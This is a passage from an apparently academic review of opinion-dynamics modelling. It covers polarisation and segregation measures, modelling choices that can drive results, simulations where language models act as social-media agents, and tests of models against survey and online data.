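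Musco, Ugander and colleagues (2021), in *How to Quantify Polarization in Models of Opinion Dynamics*, argue for measuring grouping instead of variance. Under DeGroot averaging, variance tends towards zero, but they found that measures of grouping often rise at first. For example, suppose two pairs of agents start with opinions of 1 and −0.2 in one pair and 0.2 and −1 in the other. Each agent gives 45 per cent of its weight to itself, 45 per cent to its partner and 5 per cent to each member of the other pair. After one round, both agents in the first pair are at 0.32 and both in the second are at −0.32. Variance has fallen from 0.52 to 0.10, but the bimodality coefficient has risen from 0.54 to 1 because the differences within each pair have disappeared while the pairs still differ from each other.

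The coefficient may well match how people perceive polarisation, as Musco and colleagues suggest, but replacing variance with it altogether would be a mistake. Twenty rounds later, the two pairs are at about 0.004 and −0.004, and the coefficient is still 1. It is also 1 when 499 agents agree and one doesn't, because any population with exactly two opinions gets the maximum score.

Some measures let the modeller choose how much grouping counts. The Esteban-Ray measure, which comes from research on income, adds up the distances between all pairs of agents and uses an exponent $\alpha$ to give extra weight to large groups that share an opinion. On an 11-point scale from −1 to 1, when $\alpha$ is 0, an even spread scores 0.73 and two equal camps at −0.6 and 0.6 score 0.60. When $\alpha$ is 1, the even spread scores 0.13 and the camps still score 0.60. Because $\alpha$ can change which distribution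 scores higher, a paper that uses this measure should show that its conclusion holds for more than one value of $\alpha$.

It is best to report variance, extremeness, the effective number of clusters and a bimodality measure, along with a histogram of final opinions. The modeller should choose the main measure before running the model, because with this many measures, one will probably show an effect. A model with fake news also needs a measure of error, sharing or exposure.

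### Measuring segregation in the network

None of these measures shows who is connected to whom. Musco and colleagues use local agreement, which is the share of an agent's contacts who are on the same side of the mean opinion as the agent, averaged over all agents. If links are random, local agreement is about 50 per cent in a population with two equal camps. It rises to 82 per cent (0.9² + 0.1²) with a 90 to 10 split, because most people's contacts belong to the majority. A local agreement of 90 per cent is therefore strong evidence of segregation when the camps are equal, but weak evidence when the split is 90 to 10.

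The remedy is to shuffle the links at random while keeping each agent's number of links, and compare the real network with the shuffled ones. *Quantifying opinion homophily in online social networks* (Luan, Pansanella and colleagues, 2026) does this with data from Reddit and Twitter. One of its measures is the gap between a user's opinion and the average opinion of the accounts that user follows or replies to. But a neutral user who follows equal numbers of accounts at −1 and 1 has a gap of zero, just like a user who follows only neutral accounts, so the paper also measures how widely opinions vary among the accounts a user follows or replies to.

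Another common measure is disagreement, which *Evaluation and Control of Opinion Polarization and Disagreement* (2021) defines by the differences in opinion between neighbours in the network. A recommender that cut every link between two camps would reduce disagreement to zero without changing anyone's mind. A paper that reports falling disagreement as a success should show that polarisation and segregation did not also rise.

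### Choices that can produce a result by themselves

Random starting opinions can be drawn in several ways, so they are not necessarily neutral. *Mean-field analysis for cognitively-grounded opinion dynamics with confirmation bias* (2024) used an approximation to predict the outcomes of 10,000 random starts for 100 agents. Under the same rule and strength of bias, the predicted outcome was polarisation for some starts and consensus at an extreme for others. The paper compared opinions drawn evenly from the scale with opinions built from random arguments. The standard deviation is 0.58 for an even spread, but 0.32 if each opinion is the average of ten random arguments for or against.

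Population size matters most near a boundary between outcomes, where small populations give mixed results. A simple check is to repeat a few settings with more agents. *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems* did this at five settings with 12 runs each, and found that increasing the population from 40 to 60 agents changed its two main measures by at most 0.02. This is reassuring for populations of that size, but a claim about a national electorate needs a check with thousands of agents.

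The order in which agents update can change a model's outcome. Weimer, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Agent Scheduling in Opinion Dynamics*, listed the update schedules of 22 published models and found that modellers rarely justify their choice. For example, an agent at 0.5 might hear two sources, at 1 and at 0, and keep a quarter of its own opinion. If it takes in both at once with equal weight, it stays at 0.5. If it moves halfway towards each in turn, it ends at 0.375 when it hears the source at 0 last and at 0.625 when it hears the source at 1 last. Weimer and colleagues pushed the final consensus of 1,000 agents towards one end of the scale only by updating the agents in order of opinion. Random ordering removes this bias on average. But a recommender also puts posts in order, so if agents in a model read posts one by one, the reading order alone may produce an effect.

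In the Sznajd model, two neighbours who share an opinion convince everyone around them. *Combined update scheme in the Sznajd model* reports that full consensus becomes much rarer when all agents update at once. Modellers can test for this effect by updating a random fraction of the agents at each step, as Starnini and colleagues describe. A fraction of 1 means that all agents update simultaneously, and a fraction of one over the population size means that one agent updates at a time. If the result changes between these extremes, the modeller has to say which schedule resembles real conversation, and why.

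The network can reverse a result even when the confidence bound stays the same. Kurahashi-Nakamura, Mäs and Lorenz (2016), in *Robust Clustering in Generalized Bounded Confidence Models*, compare the usual model with one in which a threshold of 0.15 determines the initial links, which then stay fixed. The usual model produces lasting clusters, but with fixed links the clusters are temporary and the population reaches consensus. This is because agents keep listening to contacts whose opinions have drifted away, so chains of contacts continue to connect the whole population. Schawe, Fontaine and Hernández (2021), in *The bridges to consensus*, add that the choice of measure can hide such network effects. They measured the share of agents in the largest cluster and found differences between networks that earlier work had missed by looking for unanimity.

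Adding noise is another useful test, because a small amount merged the camps in Mäs and Flache's model. Papers use "noise" for different things, such as a small random change to an opinion or its replacement with a completely new one. Both are worth trying, because a small change can leave an agent in its camp, while a new opinion may put it halfway between two camps, where it can connect them.

### Varying the parameters

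Sensitivity analysis means changing a model's parameters to see which ones affect the result. According to *Sensitivity analysis* (2016), researchers who use agent-based models often skip it or do only part of it. Even a parameter that looks like a technical detail can matter. In *Strategies for preventing and reversing polarized online discourse* (2026), increasing the size of each opinion update was enough to make runaway polarisation more likely.

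Changing one parameter at a time is a good start, because the effects are easy to understand. But it misses interactions between parameters, and it explores very little when there are many of them, because all the settings it tries lie within a ball around the baseline. That ball fills 79 per cent of the possible settings with two parameters, but only 0.25 per cent with ten. The modeller should also run a few hundred random combinations. Ligtenberg, ten Broeke and van Voorn (2016), in *Which Sensitivity Analysis Method Should I Use for My Agent-Based Model?*, warn that standard methods may reveal too little about models with many nonlinear interactions, so it is also worth looking at individual runs.

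The steps between tested values should also be small. Rainer Hegselmann reexamined his bounded-confidence model in *Bounded Confidence Revisited* (2023) and found that he and Krause had been wrong to expect smooth transitions. From the same starting opinions, agents who reach consensus at one confidence bound can fail to reach it at a larger one. These reversals matter most when simulating one particular population, because averages over many random starts can hide them.

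Hegselmann also found that ordinary computer arithmetic isn't exact enough to locate every reversal. With a bound of 0.3, a standard program treats agents at 0.2 and 0.5 as close enough to influence each other but agents at 0.1 and 0.4 as too far apart, because it computes the second difference as slightly more than 0.3. Differences exactly equal to the bound are rare among random opinions but common among evenly spaced ones, and using exact fractions avoids the problem.

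### When to stop

With continuous opinions, agents can approach agreement forever without reaching it. *Finite-size effects on the convergence time in continuous-opinion dynamics* (2021) points out that the modeller therefore has to choose what counts as consensus. Suppose two agents start 1 apart and each moves a tenth of the way towards the other at every meeting. They are within 0.01 of each other after 21 meetings and within 0.0001 after 42, so the stricter tolerance doubles the reported time.

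Stopping a run when no opinion has changed for a while risks ending it too early. If only one pair of agents in a hundred could still influence each other, there is a 37 per cent chance that 100 random meetings in a row would change nothing. In the Deffuant model without stubborn agents or noise, it is safer to stop once the agents within each cluster nearly agree and the gaps between clusters exceed the confidence bound.

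Runs with noise or with zealots on both sides never settle. The modeller can discard the early part of each of these runs and average over a long later period. To check that the discarded part was long enough, the modeller can start some runs from consensus and others from two camps. The averages should be the same.

A time limit is still necessary, but it can affect the measured outcome. *Do the right thing* (2010) used limits of 10, 100 and 10,000 interactions per agent. Its populations settled quickly well inside the region of consensus, but the time needed rose abruptly near the boundary with lasting coexistence. A short limit would make these slow runs look divided. The average time to consensus can also mislead. In one case in *Agent Based Models and Opinion Dynamics as Markov Chains* (2011), only about 60 per cent of runs had reached consensus by the average time.

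Some end states take so many meetings to reach that a real population would probably never get there. An election, a scandal or a new law would change opinions first, and the process would effectively start again. *Agent Based Models and Opinion Dynamics as Markov Chains* gives this as a reason to study how opinions change on the way to consensus as well as the final state. For an election campaign, the relevant result is the distribution of opinions after as many meetings as people have during a campaign.

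To convert meetings into days, the modeller has to assume how often people meet, because a simulated step has no fixed length. The slowest consensus in Sîrbu and colleagues' model would take under three years if people discussed the issue ten times a day, but about 188 years if they discussed it once a week. The size of each opinion change matters just as much. An agent that moves 10 per cent of the way towards a source once a day behaves almost exactly like one that moves 1 per cent ten times a day. The modeller can't tell from a simulation which is right, and so needs data on how often people meet and how much each meeting changes their opinions. If the model also includes posts and new links, it needs a realistic rate for each, since speeding up one of them can change the outcome as well as the timing.

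### A checklist for published simulations

| What to check | Failure it detects |
|---|---|
| The paper reports every combination of its main ingredients | an effect credited to one ingredient that also needs another |
| Switching an ingredient off keeps the numbers of agents and messages the same | an effect of population size or message volume |
| Each run has new starting opinions and a new network, and the paper gives standard errors | a result that depends on luck or on one unusual network |
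| A histogram of final opinions accompanies the summary measures | "polarisation" that is an even spread, or two camps that barely differ |
| The paper states how it counts clusters, including tiny ones | thresholds that differ only because of the counting |
| The paper compares segregation with shuffled links | like-minded contacts that come from one camp being larger |
| The result holds for other starting opinions and larger populations | a split that was present at the start, or that only small groups show |
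| The result holds for another order of updating and another network | an effect of the schedule or of who can meet whom |
| The result survives a little noise | camps that last only because nothing disturbs them |
| The authors varied parameters together and in small steps | a result that needs one narrow combination of values |
| Longer runs give the same outcome | a temporary state reported as final |
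| The paper converts meetings into a plausible length of time | an end state that would take longer than the issue lasts |

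## Replacing the update rule with a language model

In a numerical model, the modeller writes the update rule and can change it to see what happens. Since 2023, a growing number of researchers have replaced this rule with a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. Agents exchange written posts instead of numbers, and the language model determines how each reader's opinion changes. The tipping experiments with language models studied the models themselves, but these simulations use them to represent people.

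### From a prompt to a number

Safarpoor Dehkordi, Nasim and colleagues (2026), in *Polarization Dynamics Under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-Based Online Social Networks*, published their prompts in full, so their simulation is a good one to follow step by step. Opinions run from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.2, and each of the 11 values has a label, such as "neutral or undecided" for 0 and "leaning in favor" for 0.4. Stubbornness has five labels. The lowest is "very open to changing your mind", and the highest describes someone with a firm view who seldom gives it up. The language model receives only the labels. Each step of the simulation has three parts:

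1. The program picks an agent, favouring the more active ones, and the language model writes a post of one to three sentences that fits the agent's stance.
2. The program delivers the post to the agent's contacts.
3. For each reader, the language model receives the post, the reader's stance and stubbornness, and a note on whether the author is a contact. It returns one of the 11 stance labels, which the program converts back into a number.

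If a reader at 0.4 comes back as "slightly in favor", for example, its opinion is now 0.2.

Other designs differ mainly in how they obtain the opinion score and what the agent remembers. In *Simulating Opinion Dynamics with Networks of LLM-based Agents*, Chuang, Goyal and colleagues (2023) let agents react in their own words to what they read, and a second language model scored each reaction on a five-point scale. In *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026), each prompt contains the agent's initial opinion and up to ten posts from its neighbours.

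Language models are attractive mainly because they let agents respond to wording. In an experiment by Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues, agents who opposed remote work read a post in favour of it and moved an average of 0.23 towards its author's opinion. When the post also included the sentence "Honestly, anyone who thinks otherwise just isn't paying attention", they moved only 0.06. An update formula that represents both posts as 0.6 can't produce this difference.

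However, the prompt had already described this reaction, stating that a strongly opposing post can provoke resistance, especially one that feels "extreme, preachy, or dismissive". The test therefore shows that a language model can recognise a dismissive sentence and apply the instruction, but it doesn't measure how much such a sentence puts people off.

### Measuring the hidden rule

A language model has no update formula to inspect, but a modeller can measure its responses, as an experimenter would with people. Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues combined 11 opinions for the author, 11 for the reader and five levels of stubbornness, with ten answers per combination, or 6,050 answers per language model. They did this for two small OpenAI models and for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash:

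| | DeepSeek | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most open agents: chance that a post changes their opinion | 64% | 78% | 72% |
| Most stubborn agents: the same chance | 33% | 51% | 37% |
| Reader becomes more extreme after a milder post from its own side | 18% | 23% | 22% |
| Reader moves further towards its own side after a post from the other side | 27% | 40% | 31% |
| Average drift per post | −0.029 | none detected | +0.022 |

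Agents described as people who "rarely change" their view changed it after a third to a half of the posts. A modeller who needs zealots should therefore keep their opinions fixed in the program and never use the language model to update them.

Readers were most likely to change their opinion when they were 0.4 to 0.6 away from the author, and the chance fell to between 8 and 24 per cent when the two were at opposite ends of the scale. The hidden rule therefore resembles a soft confidence bound combined with distancing. Distancing was much more common than in the Groningen experiments, where only 7 to 9 per cent of students moved away from their partner's opinion. The situations differed, since the students saw only an opinion, without a written argument. But listing resistance in the prompt as a possible reaction probably produces more of it.

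The small drifts in the last row matter too. An average agent reads about ten posts in a run without recommendations, so if the drift stayed constant, DeepSeek agents would move almost 0.3 against remote work whatever they read.

Stubbornness in this simulation also differs from stubbornness in the Friedkin-Johnsen model. A stubborn agent changes its opinion more slowly, but nothing draws it back to its original stance, because the prompt includes only its current stance. Repeating the starting opinion in every prompt, as *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* does, should come closer to partial stubbornness.

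Even then, the result depends on the language model. He and colleagues kept each agent's initial opinion in the dialogue and found that opinions largely followed the Friedkin-Johnsen model. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) discusses their study and finds that this holds only for some families of language models. In other families, agents behaved as if they were attached to a view other than their initial one, and opinions moved outside the range of the initial opinions, which is impossible under the Friedkin-Johnsen rule. Switching to another language model can therefore change the update rule even if the prompt stays the same.

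### Recommended links and recommended posts

The main experiment by Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues compares a recommender that adds lasting links to the network with one that shows individual posts to people who aren't contacts of the author. The population has 100 agents with five contacts each on average, and a run lasts 200 steps. The first recommender adds 200 links before the run starts, and the second shows every post to four extra readers. Both raise the average audience of a post from five to nine.

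Each version selects people in one of two ways. The first uses the overlap between two agents' contacts, so two agents who have four contacts each and share two of them score 2/6. The second combines closeness in the network with similarity of opinion.

Without a recommender, polarisation (the variance of opinions) ended at 0.64 on average over ten runs, and extremeness at 0.80. Both have a maximum of 1. All four recommenders increased both measures. Extremeness rose by 0.10 to 0.12. Polarisation rose by 0.05 to 0.12, and rose most when the recommender showed posts to like-minded people nearby in the network. These differences were statistically significant. Recommended links and recommended posts had similar effects, although a link lasts for the whole run and a recommended post reaches each extra reader once.

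Much of the increase came from the larger audience. When the researchers stopped each run with a recommender at the number of exposures the baseline had reached after 200 steps, the difference in polarisation shrank to between 0.04 and 0.08. They report no significance tests for these smaller differences, and polarisation varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 0.15. The experiment also lacks a recommender that picks people at random, so it is hard to separate the effect of whom the recommender selects from the effect of simply reaching people outside the author's circle.

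Extremeness was 0.80 even without a recommender, which is more striking than what the recommenders added. The agents started with opinions spread around neutral, and averaging would have drawn them together. The movement toward the extremes must come from the language model's responses to the prompt, and the recommenders mostly sped it up.

The result otherwise held up well. In a network with five communities, polarisation rose by 0.07 to 0.14. It also rose in most runs with other language models and with three other topics that don't usually make people hostile to their opponents (online study, public transport and online shopping). More recommendations generally made polarisation faster, though very large numbers sometimes led to a lower final level.

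The prompt is the closest thing this simulation has to an update rule, and its wording stayed the same throughout. The most useful extra check would be to delete the prompt's descriptions of reinforcement, persuasion and pushback and run everything again.

Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues also argue that numerical models miss effects of network structure. They placed 20 agents at −1 and 20 at 1, with few links between the two groups, and varied the number of links within each group. Opinions in the language-model simulation developed differently each time. The researchers argue that links within the groups make no difference to the outcome in the numerical models, because DeGroot agents always reach consensus, agents with a small confidence bound never influence the other group, and the Friedkin-Johnsen model gives the same expected polarisation every time.

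The last claim depends on the version of the model. If each agent has a susceptibility of 0.5 and divides its weight equally among its contacts, the groups settle at roughly −0.63 and 0.63 in the sparsest network, where about 30 per cent of the average agent's contacts belong to the other group. They settle at roughly −0.93 and 0.93 in the densest network, where only 4 per cent do. The DeGroot agents would also take far longer to agree in the densest network. The advantage of language models over formulas is therefore clearer for tone than for network structure.

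### Agents that drift towards the truth

Chuang and colleagues gave ten agents, all running on GPT-3.5, evenly spread opinions on questions with a known answer, such as whether global warming is a conspiracy. In each of 100 steps, one agent wrote a tweet and another reacted to it. The researchers tried 15 topics, presenting either the true claim or its opposite for each. They also instructed some agents to show confirmation bias. The strong version of this instruction began, "You will only believe information that supports your beliefs".

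| Instruction | False claim: average opinion | False claim: spread | True claim: average opinion | True claim: spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | −1.33 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| weak confirmation bias | −0.96 | 0.87 | 0.56 | 0.95 |
| strong confirmation bias | −0.90 | 1.24 | −0.10 | 1.52 |

Opinions were measured on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), and all runs began with an average of 0 and a spread (standard deviation) of 1.49. Without an instruction, the agents largely rejected false claims and leaned towards true ones, whatever opinions their personas had started with. Agreeableness can't explain this, since agreeable agents would have accepted both kinds of claim or converged on the middle of the scale.

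A language model's factual knowledge is a serious problem in simulations of fake news. If agents reject a false story because the model was trained on accurate information, a simulated fact-check will look either unnecessary or remarkably effective.

The confirmation-bias instruction prevents the drift, but under strong bias the spread of opinions on true claims stayed about where it began. The agents already disagreed at the start, so the run doesn't show how camps form. Telling agents to dismiss all opposing information is also close to setting the confidence bound by hand.

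Chuang and colleagues also found that language model agents, unlike numerical ones, can make up information. When allowed to draw on information from outside the simulation, the agents invented some in about 15 per cent of cases, including conversations with imaginary friends. Instructing them to use only what happened in the simulation stopped this.

### Adding human participants

A modeller can have a language model write the posts and still update opinions with an explicit rule. In *Human-Agent Interaction in Synthetic Social Networks*, Donkers and Ziegler (2025) built a simulated platform on which GPT-4o-mini writes the posts and estimates the opinion each one expresses, from −1 to 1. A formula then changes the reader's opinion. Moderate agents move towards most posts, while extreme agents resist and can move away. With the paper's settings, a post at −0.8 moves an agent at 0.2 to about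 0.16 and an agent at 0.8 to about 0.91.

Donkers and Ziegler first ran the platform without people, using 20 agents, four of them influencers. With extreme influencers on both sides, polarisation ended higher when 70 per cent of the posts in an agent's feed came from its own side than when 100 per cent did (1.49 against 0.82 on the Esteban-Ray measure). They take this as support for the idea that opposition, not isolation, strengthens political identities. But their formula makes extreme agents move away from opponents, so the effect is largely built into the model. When the extreme influencers were all on one side, the 70 per cent feed produced much less polarisation than the 100 per cent feed (0.15 against 0.74).

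They then put 122 people on the platform, one at a time, to discuss universal basic income for ten minutes. The participants did not know that all the other users were artificial. The discussion was either heated or moderate, and 30, 50 or 70 per cent of the posts in the feed supported a basic income.

The tone of the discussion and the bias of the feed both affected how far opinions moved, but neither had a significant effect on the direction. On a five-point scale, participants' opinions changed by an average of 0.38 points in heated discussions and 0.25 in moderate ones, regardless of direction.

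Donkers and Ziegler did not test their formula against these changes, but a rough comparison is possible. Under the formula, a neutral agent that sees 70 per cent favourable posts should become more favourable. The participants were close to neutral on average, but those who saw that feed became slightly less favourable, by 0.10 in heated discussions and 0.02 in moderate ones. With about 20 people in each group, this is only weak evidence against the formula. The method is still promising because the modeller controls every post and the readers are real people. A longer study could estimate the update rule from people's responses instead of taking it from a language model.

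### Easier or harder to validate?

Critics of agent-based models have long complained that the agents are too simple and that the models have too little connection to data. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, reviewed simulations that use language models and concluded that these address the first problem but may well worsen the second. Many of the studies relied only on a judgement that the agents' behaviour was believable. Even the most careful ones did not adequately show that the results were accurate enough for their purpose.

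The two researchers also used the method themselves in *Can We Fix Social Media?* (2025), where they gave agents distinct personas and let them post, repost and follow one another on a very simple platform. The platform produced echo chambers, a small elite with most of the visibility, and outsized influence for extreme users. The researchers then tried six remedies, including hiding like and share counts and using bridging algorithms, which favour posts that appeal across political divides.

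Checking that a simulated platform has the problem is a sensible first step before trying to fix it. But the test is easy to pass, because Santos and colleagues obtained lasting division from friend-of-friend recommendations alone, without a language model. Larooij and Törnberg acknowledge in their review that several mechanisms can produce the same pattern.

A common worry is that small changes in wording alter the results. In *POSIM*, Zhang, Qiao and colleagues (2026) gave agents different descriptions of the same situation and scored the stability of their decisions from 0 to 1. Their design, in which agents reason in separate steps about beliefs, motives and actions, scored 0.70, while three simpler designs scored between 0.54 and 0.63. The scores are rough because another language model assigned them, but a fixed formula would score 1. The best response is to write several versions of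 the prompt, run them all and report how much the results vary, as one would with random seeds.

Language models also tend to make the members of each group too alike, according to Starnini and colleagues, though they can reproduce average differences between groups. This matters for polarisation because a simulation can lose most of the people who might connect opposing camps. Suppose two parties have average opinions of −0.4 and 0.4, and opinions within each party follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.4. About 16 per cent of each party then sits on the other party's side of neutral. With a standard deviation of 0.2, only about 2 per cent does. Researchers have responded by building personas from individual survey answers and by training separate models on posts from different partisan communities.

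Starnini and colleagues also report that language models' predictions correlate strongly with human experimental results but often exaggerate the size of the effects. If that holds for platform interventions, the simulations should be better at ranking options than at predicting how much each would achieve. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) proposes a use that needs little more than a ranking, which is to compare several interventions in simulation before testing with people. Simulating first helps because browser-extension experiments are expensive and platforms increasingly restrict researchers' access.

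Agreeableness is easier to correct, at least on the surface. Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues' prompts state that the agent need not be polite or balanced. Zhang and colleagues gave agents psychological types, one of which includes the belief that "the harsher the words, the more satisfying it feels". For one event, the simulated mix of rational and irrational posts had a similarity of 0.79 to the real mix with their full design, and 0.54 when the language model responded directly. The posts became more realistic, but the simulation can't explain where the anger came from because the modellers supplied it.

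The hardest objection to answer is that a simulation may reproduce a result only because the language model was trained on descriptions of it. The training data include descriptions of echo chambers and accounts of famous experiments. Disguising the topic doesn't always help. Chuang and colleagues called every claim "Theory XYZ", but their agents still drifted towards the accepted answer. A better safeguard is to simulate events that happened after the model's training. Zhang and colleagues used Qwen2.5, released in September 2024, to simulate three controversies that peaked on the Chinese platform Weibo in 2025. However, one of them began with an incident in 2023, so the model may have been trained on accounts of it.

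### What POSIM matched

The Weibo comparison is also one of the most detailed with human data so far. Zhang and colleagues simulated between 1,530 and 1,987 real users per event and built each agent from what that user had posted before the simulation began. They compared the output with the real event and with a rule-based model that used no language model:

| Event | Correlation with real activity over time: POSIM | Rule-based | Distance from the real mix of actions: POSIM | Rule-based |
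|---|---|---|---|---|
| a public figure's luxury earrings | 0.809 | 0.808 | 0.19 | 0.43 |
| a harassment case at a university library | 0.750 | 0.681 | 0.07 | 0.32 |
| a restaurant chain's pre-prepared food | 0.727 | 0.664 | 0.15 | 0.31 |

POSIM was much better at predicting whether users would like, repost, comment or write something new. It was only slightly better at predicting when they would be active, and no better for the first event. The timing depends mainly on a separate part of the program that makes activity surge after a news event and then fade. The researchers supplied the real news events on schedule. When they replaced this part of the program with a constant level of activity, the correlation for the first event fell from 0.81 to 0.24.

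POSIM's posts were also close to the real ones in vocabulary and, for two of the three events, in emotional tone. But none of the nine measures compares the beliefs of simulated and real users, so POSIM is better supported as a model of how people behave during an online controversy than of how they change their minds.

Zhang and colleagues nevertheless used POSIM to test ways of calming the public. Encouraging all agents to analyse the matter rationally cut the share of negative emotion from 84 to 57 per cent, while encouraging empathy raised it to 88. They call this an "empathy paradox" and explain that empathetic agents absorb more of the anger around them. POSIM also uses a formula to spread emotions between neighbours, and the strength of that effect may determine whether encouraging empathy increases negative emotion. A modeller could check this by switching the formula off, but only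 an experiment with real users could show whether the paradox exists outside the simulation.

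## Testing a model against surveys and online records

A simulation may look realistic and still fail to predict what people will think next year, whether it runs on a formula or a language model. A modeller can test it by starting it from real opinions at one date, having it predict opinions at a later date, and comparing the prediction with what people said then.

### From answers to a forecast

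The test has four steps:

1. Convert survey answers or posts into opinions on the model's scale.
2. Calibrate the model by choosing the parameter values that best fit the early data, for example from 2010 to 2015.
3. Keep those values, start the model from the opinions of 2016, and predict those of 2017.
4. Compare the model's error with the error of a forecast that nothing changes.

The conversion usually subtracts the lowest possible answer and divides by the range of the scale, so a 7 on a scale from 0 to 10 becomes 0.7. A scale from 1 to 10 has no middle answer, but Starnini and colleagues note that many respondents may treat 5 as one. The conversion puts these neutral people at 0.44, just below the midpoint of 0.5.

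Posts need more interpretation than survey answers. For two of their three datasets, Luan and colleagues estimated each user's opinion from the average sentiment of the user's posts. Sentiment can mislead, because an angry post about an anti-vaccine march may come from a supporter of vaccines. Having people read a sample of the posts would show how often these estimates are wrong.

A common measure of error is the Wasserstein distance, which is how far the average person would have to move to turn the predicted distribution into the real one. If the model puts 10 per cent of people at 0.4 when they are really at 0.6, and is otherwise correct, the distance is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. Adding up these distances over all predicted dates gives the total error $E$, and the explained variance is

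$$V = 1 - \frac{E_{\text{model}}}{E_{\text{no change}}}$$

A perfect model scores 1, and a model that is only as accurate as the no-change forecast scores 0. If the model's error is 0.33 and the no-change error is 0.30, the score is 1 − 0.33/0.30 = −0.10, which means that copying the old data would have given a more accurate forecast.

Opinions change slowly, so it matters whether a model predicts them more accurately than the assumption that they stay the same. If 95 per cent of users hold the same opinion from one month to the next, a model that predicts 94 per cent of opinions correctly is less accurate than that assumption.

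### Four models and six survey series

In *Testing the validity of multiple opinion dynamics models*, Moor-Smith and Carpentras ran this test on the Deffuant model, the Hegselmann-Krause model, the rule Carpentras and colleagues had derived from an experiment, and the Duggins model, whose agents differ in intolerance, susceptibility and conformity.

They began with simulated data, for which they knew the true parameter values. They generated 100 datasets per model, each time drawing random parameter values, starting 1,000 agents with evenly spread opinions and recording ten successive opinion distributions. They then calibrated the same model on the first five distributions of each dataset, without giving the calibration program the original parameter values.

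When opinions had changed enough, the calibrated models did about as well as the originals. Three of the models still did so with a little added noise, but their scores fell towards zero as the noise increased. The Duggins model did poorly even without added noise. It draws new traits for its agents in every run, and 72 per cent of its reruns with the correct parameter values did worse than the no-change forecast.

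When opinions had changed very little, even the model that had produced the data could be less accurate than the no-change forecast. Suppose only one pair of agents meets between two dates. The no-change forecast is wrong about that pair. A rerun of the true model will probably pick a different pair, and is then wrong about both. In such cases the calibration program beat the true model by reducing the number of meetings or the confidence bound almost to zero. The agents then kept their opinions, which Moor-Smith and Carpentras call "freezing".

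For real data they used the European Social Survey, which has questioned people in more than 30 countries every two years or so since 2002. They kept the eleven countries that had followed the standard procedure in all eleven rounds, and only considered questions on which the distances between successive rounds added up to at least 0.3. From these they chose six series:

- trust in other people in Hungary
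- happiness in Portugal
- religious belief in Portugal
- attitudes to immigration in the United Kingdom
- trust in the United Nations in Slovenia
- satisfaction with democracy in Finland

The scores clustered around zero in all six. No model consistently beat the no-change forecast, and calibration again tended to freeze the agents. A frozen model also can't be used to advise a platform or a government, because its agents don't influence one another and so it predicts that removing bots or changing the recommender would have no effect.

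### How much the failure proves

Moor-Smith and Carpentras warn against extending their result to all opinion-dynamics models, since they tested only four. But they argue that opinions in the six series changed enough for calibration to work, and that these four models therefore can't represent how real opinions changed.

In the Deffuant model, two agents who compromise move by equal amounts in opposite directions, so the average opinion never changes. If everyone in Finland became more satisfied with democracy by 0.03, the no-change forecast would have an error of 0.03, and no choice of parameters could bring the Deffuant model's error below that. Parameters that keep every opinion fixed would then give the best available forecast. The other models had a related limitation. Their only input was the previous distribution of opinions, so they could not account for a recession or a scandal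 between two survey rounds.

Different people also answer the survey in each round, which adds noise. A total change of 0.3 over ten steps averages 0.03 per step, or about a third of a point on a scale from 0 to 10. If 1,500 people answer in each round and their opinions are evenly spread, chance differences between the samples produce a distance of about 0.011, so even a perfect model of the population would score only about 0.6. The noise makes good scores harder to reach, but it doesn't explain why the models scored around zero.

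Surveys that draw a fresh sample each time also miss changes that cancel out. If 10 per cent of people move from 4 to 6 and another 10 per cent move from 6 to 4, a fifth of the population has changed its mind, but the distribution stays the same and a forecast of no change looks perfect.

Moor-Smith and Carpentras acknowledge that the score is unfair to models with a lot of randomness. Suppose a country's average opinion rises by 0.1, falls by 0.1 or stays the same, each with a probability of one third. The no-change forecast has an average error of 0.067. A model that draws at random from the same three outcomes, with the same probabilities, describes the process perfectly. But it often draws the wrong outcome, so its average error is 0.089 and its score is −0.33. One remedy is to run the model many times and subtract from its error half the average difference between its runs. This lowers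 the model's error to 0.044 and raises its score to 0.33. The no-change error stays the same because that forecast never varies.

Two years is also a long time between survey waves. *The sensitivity of the Deffuant model to measurement error* (Carpentras and Quayle, 2021) suggests that the model may be useful only for short forecasts that start again from the latest data, as weather forecasts do.

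*Uncovering Salience-Driven Dynamics in Consumer Confidence with Generative Social Simulation* (2026) describes a better design, which would also work for political opinions. The researchers surveyed the same American adults three times, four weeks apart, between September and November 2026. Of the 1,999 people in the first wave, 1,034 gave complete answers in all three. A language-model simulation predicted how each person's answers would change, using their first answers and the public news and economic data released before each later wave. The researchers registered their main measure in advance.

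People who give an unusually gloomy answer one month tend to give a more ordinary one the next, so a model that moved everybody towards the middle would seem to predict individual changes. To account for this, the researchers held each person's first score fixed. They also compared the result with 1,000 placebo versions, in which they randomly swapped the predictions among people with similar first scores.

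### Closer fits, mostly to old data

Several studies report much better agreement with data. In *Calibrating an Opinion Dynamics Model to Empirical Opinion Distributions and Transitions*, Gestefeld and Lorenz (2023) calibrated a model to 1,235 distributions of answers about trust in institutions, also from the European Social Survey and covering different countries and years. The model reproduced most of them closely. They extended the method to the Swiss Household Panel, which records every year how much the same people trust the government. The fit depended on motivated cognition, a generalised form of the confidence bound, and was worst for people with extreme or neutral views.

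This is a fit to old data, so it doesn't conflict with the failed forecasts. A model can match the 2016 answers with one set of parameters and the 2018 answers with another, yet fail to produce the 2018 answers when started from the 2016 ones. The same applies to a 2021 model by Lorenz and colleagues. According to *Computational Agent-based Models in Opinion Dynamics* (2023), its distributions resembled survey data more closely than those of some other models, including a bounded-confidence model.

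In *The drivers of online polarization*, Valensise, Cinelli and Quattrociocchi (2022) compared three models with opinion distributions from Facebook, Twitter, Reddit and Gab. They ran their own model with 900 combinations of parameters and picked the closest match for each platform. None of the three models fitted all four platforms well, and the comparison involved no forecast. Valensise and colleagues suggest that the fitted values may reflect differences between the platforms' algorithms, with stronger filtering on Facebook. But the Facebook data were about vaccines and the Twitter data about abortion, so the topics could explain the difference just as well.

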